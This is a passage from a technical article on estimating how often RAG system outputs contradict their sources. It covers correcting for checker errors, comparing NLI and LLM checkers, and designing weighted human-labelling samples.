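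The gap between answers from memory and answers with retrieved passages in RefChecker's benchmark shows that such large differences in neutral claims are plausible. A system that often adds background knowledge could therefore appear to contradict its passages more often than a system that stays close to them but sometimes misreads them.

Correcting both scores with the same recall and false-alarm rate cannot fix the ranking of the two systems, because the formula always gives the system with the higher reported rate a higher corrected rate. With a shared false-alarm rate of 3%, the corrected rates would be 4.1% for A and 2.1% for B, nearly the reverse of the true rates. The actual false-alarm rates are 4.7% for A and 1.5% for B, because A has many more neutral claims.

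### Correcting all three labels together

The full confusion matrix solves this problem by treating neutral and supported claims separately. The rows below show how the same checker labels each type of claim. The first two columns are invented to complete the example.

| True label | Labelled supported | Labelled neutral | Labelled contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| Neutral | 10% | 80% | 10% |
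| Contradicted | 5% | 15% | 80% |

Each reported share is a weighted sum of the true shares. For example, the reported contradicted share equals 1% of the supported share plus 10% of the neutral share plus 80% of the contradicted share. The other two columns give similar equations, and solving all three recovers the true shares. In matrix form, we arrange the confusion matrix so that each column represents a true label, then multiply its inverse by the reported shares. Lee and colleagues write their two-label correction in the same way.

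For this checker, the solution for the contradicted share is approximately

p = 1.29(c − 0.01) − 0.15(n − 0.03)

where c and n are the reported shares of contradicted and neutral claims. The second term subtracts false alarms that come from neutral claims. System A has reported shares of 6.2% contradicted and 34.0% neutral, which give a corrected rate of 2%. System B's shares of 4.6% and 7.3% give 4%, so the correct order returns.

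This correction needs more human labels. If annotators labelled only 200 neutral claims, the 10% rate at which the checker flags them would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. That alone would add a margin of only about 0.3 points to B's corrected rate, but about two points to A's, which is itself only 2%.

### When the checker's errors depend on the system

Even the three-label correction assumes that the checker is equally accurate on claims from both systems. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when this assumption fails. Two language models judged whether Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B had answered exam questions correctly. On maths questions, the true accuracy of Gemma and Qwen differed by 0.3 percentage points, but the raw scores from one judge, Mistral Large, put the less accurate model ahead by 4.6 points.

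The judges did worse on biology. For Mistral Large, r − f was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's. A correction that used the same error rates for Qwen and Gemma there ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. The correction divides by r − f, so a small mismatch in error rates has a large effect when r − f is small.

Fiedler recommends measuring r − f separately for each model and checking whether the two values differ. Sharing error rates requires at least that the interval for the difference include zero, but this doesn't prove that sharing is safe. The check requires human labels for every system at least once, which removes much of the appeal of a shared correction.

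Even a high r − f is not enough for contradictions, because small errors in the false-alarm rate change the corrected rate a lot.

There is evidence that checkers' false-alarm rates vary with the system. In the RefChecker test described earlier, Hu and colleagues masked the relevant facts in the source text, so every claim should have been labelled neutral. The table shows how often three checkers labelled these claims contradicted when the source text consisted of retrieved passages.

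| Checker | Claims from GPT-3.5 | Claims from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 6.3% |
| RoBERTa-NLI | 10.6% | 11.1% |
| Claude 2 | 20.0% | 32.3% |

Claude 2 flagged claims as contradicted at a rate 12 percentage points higher for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5. The percentages are consistent with samples of about 405 and 350 claims, so chance is an unlikely explanation unless the errors were heavily clustered. A developer who relied on Claude 2 could have concluded that GPT-4 contradicted its passages more often, although the test was designed to contain no contradictions. The other two checkers each had similar rates for both models. These are 2023 models, and hiding facts creates unusual source texts, so the size of the gap may not apply to current checkers.

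### The same texts, scored by different checkers

Contradiction rates from different checkers are even harder to compare. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, Deka and Singh (2026) had language models write evidence about biomedical claims, then used four NLI models to compare it with trusted reference evidence.

| NLI model | Supported | Neutral | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioLinkBERT-MedNLI | 67% | 9% | 23% |
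| PubMedBERT-MNLI-MedNLI | 52% | 7% | 42% |
| RoBERTa-large-MNLI | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| DeBERTa-v3 (two labels) | 25% | – | – |

The four models almost certainly scored the same texts. Each has results for 150 runs averaging 1,700.7 texts, with the same average word overlap with the reference evidence and the same share of very short texts. The differences in the table therefore come from the NLI models rather than the evidence.

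Two checkers can have similar contradiction rates but disagree on most texts. BioLinkBERT and RoBERTa labelled 23% and 21% of the texts contradicted, but their shares of the other labels differ so much that they must have labelled at least 62% of the texts differently. They may have flagged mostly different texts as contradicted.

Deka and Singh found that the choice of NLI model affected the average share of supported texts more than many differences between system types did. They treat the results as a sensitivity check rather than a measure of faithfulness. The labels may have been less stable because the texts were short passages rather than single claims, and one passage can contain both supported and contradicted statements.

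Human ratings do not show which NLI model was closest to the truth. Two annotators rated 100 outputs and agreed exactly on how well the evidence was supported in 56 of them. They rated it at least partly supported in only 11 of those 56. This low share casts some doubt on BioLinkBERT's 67%, but the researchers had deliberately chosen many difficult outputs.

Changing the checker can also change which system looks best. Ji and colleagues report contradiction rates for three medical RAG systems, averaged over four datasets. The table shows the rates from text alone, without the medical database.

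| System | Checked by GPT-4.1 | Checked by the small medical models |
|---|---|---|
| Med42-Llama3-8B | 18.1% | 24.3% |
| Meditron3-8B | 20.6% | 14.6% |
| Med-Qwen2-7B | 21.8% | 20.7% |

Med42 has the lowest rate according to GPT-4.1 and the highest according to the small models. The two set-ups may have used different models to extract the claims, so the checkers might not explain the whole change. MedRedQA, the dataset on which GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o disagreed about most labels, also strongly affects GPT-4.1's averages.

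Two tools sometimes use the same name for different measures. Ji and colleagues report a "hallucination" rate of 8.6% with MedRAGChecker and 19.5% with RAGChecker for Med42's answers to LiveQA's consumer health questions. MedRAGChecker counts contradicted claims, while RAGChecker defines its metrics by whether a text entails a claim. Some of the gap is therefore probably due to the different definitions rather than to differences in accuracy.

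### When one flag fails the whole answer

Claim-level false alarms are more serious if a single contradicted label is enough to reject an answer. If the errors are independent, a sound answer with k claims has a 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ chance of at least one false alarm, the same formula as for several passages. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, the checker would reject about a third of sound answers that contain 20 claims.

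| Claims in the answer | 0.5% false-alarm rate | 2% false-alarm rate | 5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 10% | 23% |
| 10 | 5% | 18% | 40% |
| 20 | 10% | 33% | 64% |
| 40 | 18% | 55% | 87% |

To reject no more than 5% of sound 20-claim answers, the checker would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.26% per claim.

The checker's errors within an answer are probably not independent, which lowers these figures. If the 20 claims came in five groups of four, and the checker always wrongly flagged either all four claims in a group or none, a 2% false-alarm rate would lead it to reject about 10% of sound answers instead of 33%.

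Rejecting an answer if any of its claims is flagged puts systems that write long answers at a disadvantage. Suppose one system writes five claims per answer and 3% of its claims contradict its sources, while another writes 20 claims per answer and never contradicts its sources. If the checker has 80% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate, about 20% of the first system's answers will be rejected and 33% of the second's.

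Claim-level rates can have the opposite problem, because padding an answer lowers its contradiction rate. If one of an answer's ten claims is a contradiction, the rate is 10%. Adding ten claims copied from the source text lowers it to 5%, although the reader still gets the same wrong statement. Reporting the average number of claims per answer along with the contradiction rate would make the padding visible.

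Hu and colleagues tested a similar rule that failed an answer if any of its claims was neutral or contradicted. With the best pairing of extractor and checker for each setting, RefChecker gave the correct verdict on 94% of answers from memory and 82% of answers based on clean texts, but only 75% of those based on retrieved passages.

### What faithfulness scores hide

A two-label faithfulness score avoids some of these problems because it does not change when the checker confuses neutral and contradicted claims. With the confusion matrix above, system A's reported faithfulness is 59.8% (the true value is 58%) and system B's is 88.1% (the true value is 91%). Both scores are fairly accurate, and system B correctly scores higher.

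However, the score makes it hard to tell which system makes the more serious errors. Two more systems might each have 91% of their claims supported, with the remaining 9% all neutral for one and all contradicted for the other. The same checker would give them faithfulness scores of 88.3% and 87.8%. Most developers would ignore that difference, although only the second system contradicts its sources.

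Faithfulness scores also vary between tools. Ji and colleagues report that Med42's answers on LiveQA scored 82.5% with MedRAGChecker, 74.9% with RAGAS and 70.8% with RAGChecker. On the research questions in PubMedQA, the three scores were much closer, between 87.2% and 89.5%.

A faithfulness score is therefore a sound main measure of how well a system sticks to its sources, but it cannot replace a contradiction rate. A developer who reports both can see when they rank systems differently, as they would for A and B even with a perfect checker.

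### When rankings survive

A checker that mislabels some claims can still rank systems much as human labels do. Hu and colleagues ranked seven language models by their shares of supported, neutral and contradicted claims, once with human labels and once with RefChecker's. They compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. With Claude 2 as the extractor and GPT-4 as the checker, they describe the correlations as very strong in all three settings. Combinations of an open extractor and a small NLI model also had consistently strong correlations.

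The same tool was much less reliable for single answers. With Claude 2 and GPT-4, the correlation between the share of claims in each answer that humans marked as unsupported and the share that the tool marked was 0.83 for answers from memory, 0.59 with clean texts and 0.48 with retrieved passages. Random errors partly cancel out when a system's score is averaged over 100 answers, but not in the score for one answer.

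The seven models were also easy to tell apart because they ranged from Alpaca 7B to GPT-4. Weaker models probably produced both more neutral claims and more contradictions. If so, confusing the two would usually leave the models' ranking unchanged. Systems A and B are harder to rank because A has more neutral claims and B has more contradictions.

The correlation across seven models can be strong even when several pairs are ranked in the wrong order. If a checker swapped first place with second, third with fourth and fifth with sixth, Spearman's correlation would be 0.89. This matters because developers often compare two versions of the same system, which are likely to be close in quality.

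Lee and colleagues found such ranking errors on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on which of two models gave the better response. A language model's raw verdicts sometimes ranked models differently from the users' votes, and the correction brought the ranking closer to the votes. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and human labels for a tenth of the data, the correction reduced the average bias for all six models tested. But the 95% intervals for the models' win rates were still 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average, too wide to distinguish models of similar quality.

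## Which changes make the contradicted label more reliable?

Developers can make the contradicted label more precise by checking every flagged claim a second time. They can catch more contradictions by running the checker several times, and probably by letting it read the whole source text at once. The evidence for guided reasoning and knowledge graphs is weaker, because researchers have mostly measured their effect on the supported label. To find out whether any of these changes worked, developers need human labels on accepted claims as well as flagged ones.

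### Checking flagged claims a second time

In *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026), Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues had coding agents rewrite 51 published papers from short summaries, tables, figures and references. GPT-5.4 compared the rewrites with the originals and labelled each claim supported, neutral or contradictory. Claude Code, a coding agent, then re-examined every claim labelled contradictory, using the original paper's source files and code, and could change the label to supported or neutral.

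The researchers checked 97 serious contradictions by hand and found that 96% were genuine (95% interval about 90% to 98%). They don't report precision before the second check, so the size of the gain is unknown. They also counted fabrications as genuine contradictions, though some may be neutral under the three-label definitions.

Recall was not measured. A second check of this kind can't raise it, because the reviewer receives only the claims that the first checker flagged. The table shows this for 10,000 claims, 600 of them contradicted. The first checker finds 60% of the contradicted claims and wrongly flags 2% of the others. The reviewer keeps 95% of the contradicted claims it receives and clears 80% of the claims flagged by mistake.

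| Set-up | Contradictions found | Contradictions missed | False contradictions | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 360 | 240 | 188 | 66% | 60% |
| One run, then a review of flags | 342 | 258 | 38 | 90% | 57% |
| Three runs, any flag counts | 562 | 38 | 553 | 50% | 94% |
| Three runs, then a review of flags | 534 | 66 | 111 | 83% | 89% |

After one run, recall would stay at 60% even with a perfect reviewer. Running the checker three times and keeping every flag raises recall but also adds false alarms, which the reviewer can remove. The last two rows assume the best case, in which errors are independent across runs.

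Some evidence suggests that repeated runs help. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, used GPT-4.1-mini to check medical claims against European guidelines. A single run caught 36% to 41% of genuine errors. Three runs together caught 71% to 80%, close to the 73% to 80% expected if the runs were independent. True recall is probably lower, because the researchers reviewed all the flagged claims but only a small sample of the accepted ones.

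Their results also show why flagged claims need review. Of 606 flagged claims, 284 (47%) were genuine errors and 235 were mistakes by the checker. The other 87 reflected a different source or a different version of the guideline. If all 87 conflicted with the guideline text, they would count as contradicted under the three-label definitions, and precision would rise from 47% to 61%. The system rewrote flagged claims automatically, and these rewrites introduced 35% of the genuine errors in its final answers.

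A reviewer from a different model family is less likely to repeat the first checker's mistakes. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, reports that its first detector had a precision of only 36% to 57%, partly because it flagged refusals and incomplete answers. GPT-5 then reviewed every flagged answer and sorted them into contradictions, unsupported additions, omissions, refusals and unclear cases. Only the first two counted as hallucinations. But two models can still disagree often. When Masimov and colleagues had a second model judge 906 of the first model's decisions, the two agreed on 74%, with a kappa of 0.51.

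*AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial agents, counts a claim as hallucinated only if the agent's records don't support it and a second check finds outside evidence that refutes it. Without the outside evidence, 43% to 91% of the flagged claims would have been false alarms. However, the first check looks for missing support and the second tests whether the claim is true, so these figures are of little use for judging how well checkers detect conflicts with a source text. The benchmark also requires that the evidence used to refute a claim come from the same period as the claim, which would help any checker avoid false contradictions.

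### Guided reasoning

CLATTER, a method from Eliav and colleagues, explicitly instructs a model to split a claim into parts and look for a phrase in the source text that supports or refutes each one. A part with no such phrase is neutral. The claim is supported only if every part is supported. In the underlying three-label logic, one contradicted part makes the whole claim contradicted.

Across three datasets, these instructions raised the average accuracy of four reasoning models by 3.8 percentage points. Four standard models gained 1.9 points on average, but all four did worse on summaries of interviews. A smaller test on 300 claims separated the effects of the steps:

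| Instructions | Average accuracy, eight models |
|---|---|
| No special instructions | 74.1% |
| Split the claim | 73.3% |
| Split the claim and use three labels for its parts | 75.0% |
| Split the claim, use three labels and cite evidence | 76.4% |

Asking the model to separate the neutral parts of a claim from the contradicted ones helped, even though the test scored only whether the whole claim was supported. Splitting the claim did not help by itself.

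Under that scoring, the gains may not apply to the contradicted label. A model that labels a contradicted part neutral still correctly rejects the claim. On a 500-claim dataset, a gain of 3.8 points is 19 more correct answers, and all 19 could be supported claims that the model had previously rejected. Eliav and colleagues leave distinguishing contradicted from neutral claims to future work, so the effect on the contradicted label's precision and recall is unknown.

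The instructions may improve recall, since a model that looks for refuting evidence should miss fewer conflicts. In the manual analysis described earlier, they raised the share of parts for which the models handled evidence correctly from about 70% to at least 97%.

Splitting a claim can also hide a contradiction that depends on how its parts fit together. In the paper's example, the source text mentions two people called Ann Jansson, a former footballer and a racewalker who won a medal at the European Athletics Championships. The claim is that the footballer won at the championships. Each part seems supported on its own, but the parts are about different people. The models are instructed to check combinations of facts, but in the manual analysis they never found a contradiction this way.

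### Reading the whole source text at once

In *eTracer*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence on contradictions. They trained a model to label whether each source sentence supports, contradicts or is irrelevant to each sentence in an answer. One version received a single pair of sentences at a time, while the other received the whole answer and all the source documents together, so it could compare similar sentences and combine evidence.

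F1 on contradictions rose from 0.70 in the first version to 0.89 in the second, with the same underlying model and training data. Precision and recall must both have been at least 80% in the second version, while at least one was 70% or lower in the first. The gain may be smaller on real answers, because only 94 of the dataset's 3,340 contradicting pairs occurred naturally, and annotators wrote the conflicting text for the rest.

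Adding examples to a prompt mainly improved recall. With seven examples, GPT-4o's recall on contradictions in this dataset rose from 49% to 65%, while its precision fell from 91% to 87%.

### Rebalanced training and separate thresholds

Developers can include more contradictions in the training data or penalise mistakes on them more heavily. Either change usually makes a model flag more claims as contradicted, which should raise recall but can lower precision.

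Chu and colleagues got better results by giving more weight to irrelevant pairs, by far the most common kind, than to the rarer ones. Of the penalties they tried, the best counted mistakes on irrelevant pairs ten times as much as mistakes on supporting or contradicting pairs. They concluded that their model struggled mainly to reject sentences that weren't evidence, rather than to find the rarer labels.

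Ji and colleagues tried reinforcement learning, rewarding their medical checkers for each label that matched GPT-4.1's. For the checker based on Med-Qwen2-7B, this raised F1 on contradicted claims but reduced overall accuracy. The checker then labelled 76.0% of claims contradicted, up from 20.7%. The researchers kept the original training method.

If developers do balance the training data, they need to adjust the model's scores afterwards. *HaloProbe* (2026), which detects objects that image models have invented, explains why. A detector trained on equal numbers of correct and hallucinated objects learns how strongly the evidence favours one label over the other, but not how common each label is. For a checker trained on equal numbers of contradicted and other claims, the correction is

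real odds = score / (1 − score) × p / (1 − p)

where p is the prevalence. A score of 0.80 gives odds of 4 to 1. If 6% of claims are contradicted, the real odds are 4 × 0.06/0.94, or about 0.26, which means a probability of only 20%. The score would have to reach 0.94 before a contradiction was as likely as not.

Raising the threshold to 0.94 would increase precision but lower recall, and it would not make the checker better at telling contradictions from other claims. Supported and contradicted scores also need separate thresholds, because a model may be more confident about one label than the other.

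### When a knowledge graph helps

A knowledge graph is a database of linked facts, such as which drugs cause which side effects. It can correct a text checker's errors, as in the earlier aspirin example, but if the graph is incomplete, a checker can mistake a missing link for a contradiction.

Ji and colleagues tested DRKG, a graph that covered 62.7% of the pairs of medical terms in their claims, and BioPortal, which covered 94.2%. They report an average contradiction rate of 29.2% without a graph, 34.2% with DRKG, and 25.2% with BioPortal. They attribute the difference to false contradictions caused by gaps in DRKG. This is plausible, but they have no human labels to show how many of the additional contradictions were false.

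The first two averages also match the paper's tables only if they include PMC-LLaMA-13B, a model that the researchers say they excluded from the main comparison. These are the average contradiction rates for the three remaining systems:

| Text checker | No graph | DRKG | BioPortal, all linked claims | BioPortal, strong conflicts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small medical models | 19.9% | 21.1% | 20.4% | 15.0% |
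| GPT-4.1 | 20.2% | 24.9% | 21.2% | 20.0% |

With the small models, the BioPortal and DRKG graphs differ by only 0.7 points when both apply to all linked claims. Most of BioPortal's advantage comes from a rule that the researchers did not use with DRKG. That result is doubtful because it depends largely on an 11.7-point drop for one system, while the paper's text gives the rule's effect as 0.7 to 2.4 points.

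The rule uses the graph only if the text checker gives the claim a support probability above 0.7 and the graph gives it a score below 0.3. This happened for 12.3% of linked claims. The two values are then combined as

logit(P) = β × logit(t) + (1 − β) × logit(g)

where t is the text checker's support probability, g is the graph's score, β is the weight on the text and logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)). In the paper's aspirin example, t is 0.93, g is 0.05 and the combined probability is 0.18. With the recommended β of 0.7, however, the formula gives 0.72, so the claim would still pass. A result of 0.18 would require a β of about 0.26.

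The formula changes only the support score. If that score falls far enough, the claim becomes neutral or contradicted, depending on which of those two labels the text checker scored higher. The rule can therefore recover a contradiction that the text checker wrongly labelled as supported, but it cannot correct a false contradiction. It also works only if a low graph score means a real conflict. Ji and colleagues did not report results for the rule with DRKG because most of DRKG's scores fall below the cut-off.

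As explained earlier, the human check of changed verdicts gave agreement rates of 69.8% with the graph and 63.4% without it, which cannot both be right. If 69.8% is correct, the graph improved more verdicts than it worsened, but if 63.4% is correct, the reverse is true. The 63.4% figure is also impossible for a sample of 86 claims, because 54 matches would be 62.8% and 55 would be 64.0%. The paper's breakdown of changed verdicts adds up to 199 claims.

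### Showing the evidence, or abstaining

A system can also show users the passages that support or contradict a claim and let them decide. In a study by Chu and colleagues, 30 participants identified 52% of contradictions when the system marked both kinds of evidence, 28% when it linked only to whole documents, and 23% when it marked only supporting evidence.

*Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) offers a way to choose these passages with a statistical guarantee. Suppose a developer has 199 claims, each with at least one passage that humans have labelled as contradicting it. An NLI model gives every passage a contradiction probability. For each claim, the developer records the highest probability among the passages labelled as contradicting it, then sorts the 199 values from highest to lowest. For a 90% guarantee, the threshold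 is the 180th value, because 0.9 × (199 + 1) = 180. For a new claim, the system returns every passage whose contradiction probability is at least that high. It selects supporting passages in the same way, with a separate threshold.

If the retrieved passages include one that contradicts the new claim, the returned set will contain at least one such passage with a probability of at least 90%. The same applies to support, and the chance of succeeding on both sides is at least 80% when both kinds of evidence are present. These guarantees hold under three conditions:

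- The new claims and the labelled ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Random draws from the same source meet this condition.
- The search has retrieved the relevant evidence.
- The developer chose the NLI model without using the labelled claims or the new ones.

On VitaminC, a dataset that pairs claims with conflicting versions of Wikipedia text, the method included contradicting evidence for 93% of claims that had some, above the 90% target. On FEVER, another fact-checking dataset, the figure was only 82%. Jenkins and Cardei think the method fell short there because the claims came from different Wikipedia pages that varied in difficulty. The threshold for a passage to qualify was a support probability of only 0.08 on VitaminC but about 0.60 on FEVER.

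The guarantee resembles one for recall. It does not limit how many irrelevant passages the system returns or ensure that the final label is correct. On VitaminC, only 45% of the passages returned as support actually supported the claim. The system abstains if it finds no passages on either side or if the strongest evidence on each side is equally strong. In a small live test, the search found no evidence for or against 142 claims, but the system did not abstain on any of them.

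*SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) lets a system abstain when its evidence seems insufficient or inconsistent. When the system answered only 30% of the questions in a constructed benchmark, the share of answers without adequate support fell from 25.9% to 16.4%. This improves the supported label, but abstaining doesn't distinguish contradictory evidence from missing evidence. The method also transferred poorly. It beat GPT-4o on the constructed benchmark, but on another hallucination benchmark its F1 for unsafe answers was 0.33, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4o.

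### How to test a change

To estimate how many errors their checker missed, Masimov and colleagues had a clinical expert review 100 accepted claims without seeing the checker's decisions. They put the miss rate at 3.2%, with a 95% interval of 0.7% to 6.7%. That interval corresponds to 70 to 670 missed errors per 10,000 accepted claims.

A weighted sample can give a more precise answer:

1. Run the checker on all the claims and have annotators label a random sample. This gives a first estimate of prevalence.
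2. Divide all the claims into groups according to the checker's label and other warning signs, such as disagreement with a second checker.
3. Draw extra claims at random within each group, taking a larger share of the flagged and suspicious ones. Annotators should not see the checker's labels.
4. Give each labelled claim a weight equal to the size of its group divided by the number of claims labelled in that group.

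Suppose a checker has labelled 20,000 claims. Annotators label a random sample of 500 and find 22 contradictions, so the first estimate of prevalence is 4.4%, with an interval of 2.9% to 6.6%. They then label another 1,100 claims, mostly from the first three groups below. The last three columns show the human labels for all 1,600 claims.

| Group | Claims | Labelled by humans | Weight | Supported | Neutral | Contradicted |
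|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker chose contradicted | 1,000 | 300 | 3.33 | 30 | 90 | 180 |
| Checker chose neutral | 3,000 | 400 | 7.5 | 60 | 320 | 20 |
| Checker chose supported, second checker disagreed | 1,000 | 300 | 3.33 | 210 | 60 | 30 |
| Checker chose supported, second checker agreed | 15,000 | 600 | 25 | 580 | 18 | 2 |

Multiplying the counts by their weights gives an estimated confusion matrix for all 20,000 claims.

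| True label | Checker: supported | Checker: neutral | Checker: contradicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 15,200 | 450 | 100 | 15,750 |
| Neutral | 650 | 2,400 | 300 | 3,350 |
| Contradicted | 150 | 150 | 600 | 900 |
| Total | 16,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 |

The next table compares the weighted results with the raw counts. The intervals again treat claims as independent.

| Measure | Weighted estimate | Approximate 95% interval | Without weights |
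|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 4.5% | 4.1% to 5.2% | 14.5% |
| Precision | 60% | 54% to 65% | 60% |
| Recall | 67% | 57% to 73% | 78% |
| False-alarm rate | 2.1% | 1.8% to 2.4% | 8.8% |

Annotators labelled a larger share of the flagged claims than of the unflagged ones, so without weights, recall looks too high and the false-alarm rate looks more than four times as high as it is.

A simple random sample of 1,600 claims would give wider intervals, about 49% to 70% for precision and 55% to 77% for recall. The current sample improves only modestly on that recall interval because each of the two contradictions found in the last group represents 25 claims. If annotators had found none there, estimated recall would be 71%, and if they had found six, it would be 60%. A developer who needs a more precise estimate of recall can get one by labeling more claims in that group, even though nearly all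 of them will be supported.

The developer can reuse the 1,600 human labels to test a changed checker on the same claims. The weights must still come from the original groups, because those groups determined each claim's chance of being labeled.
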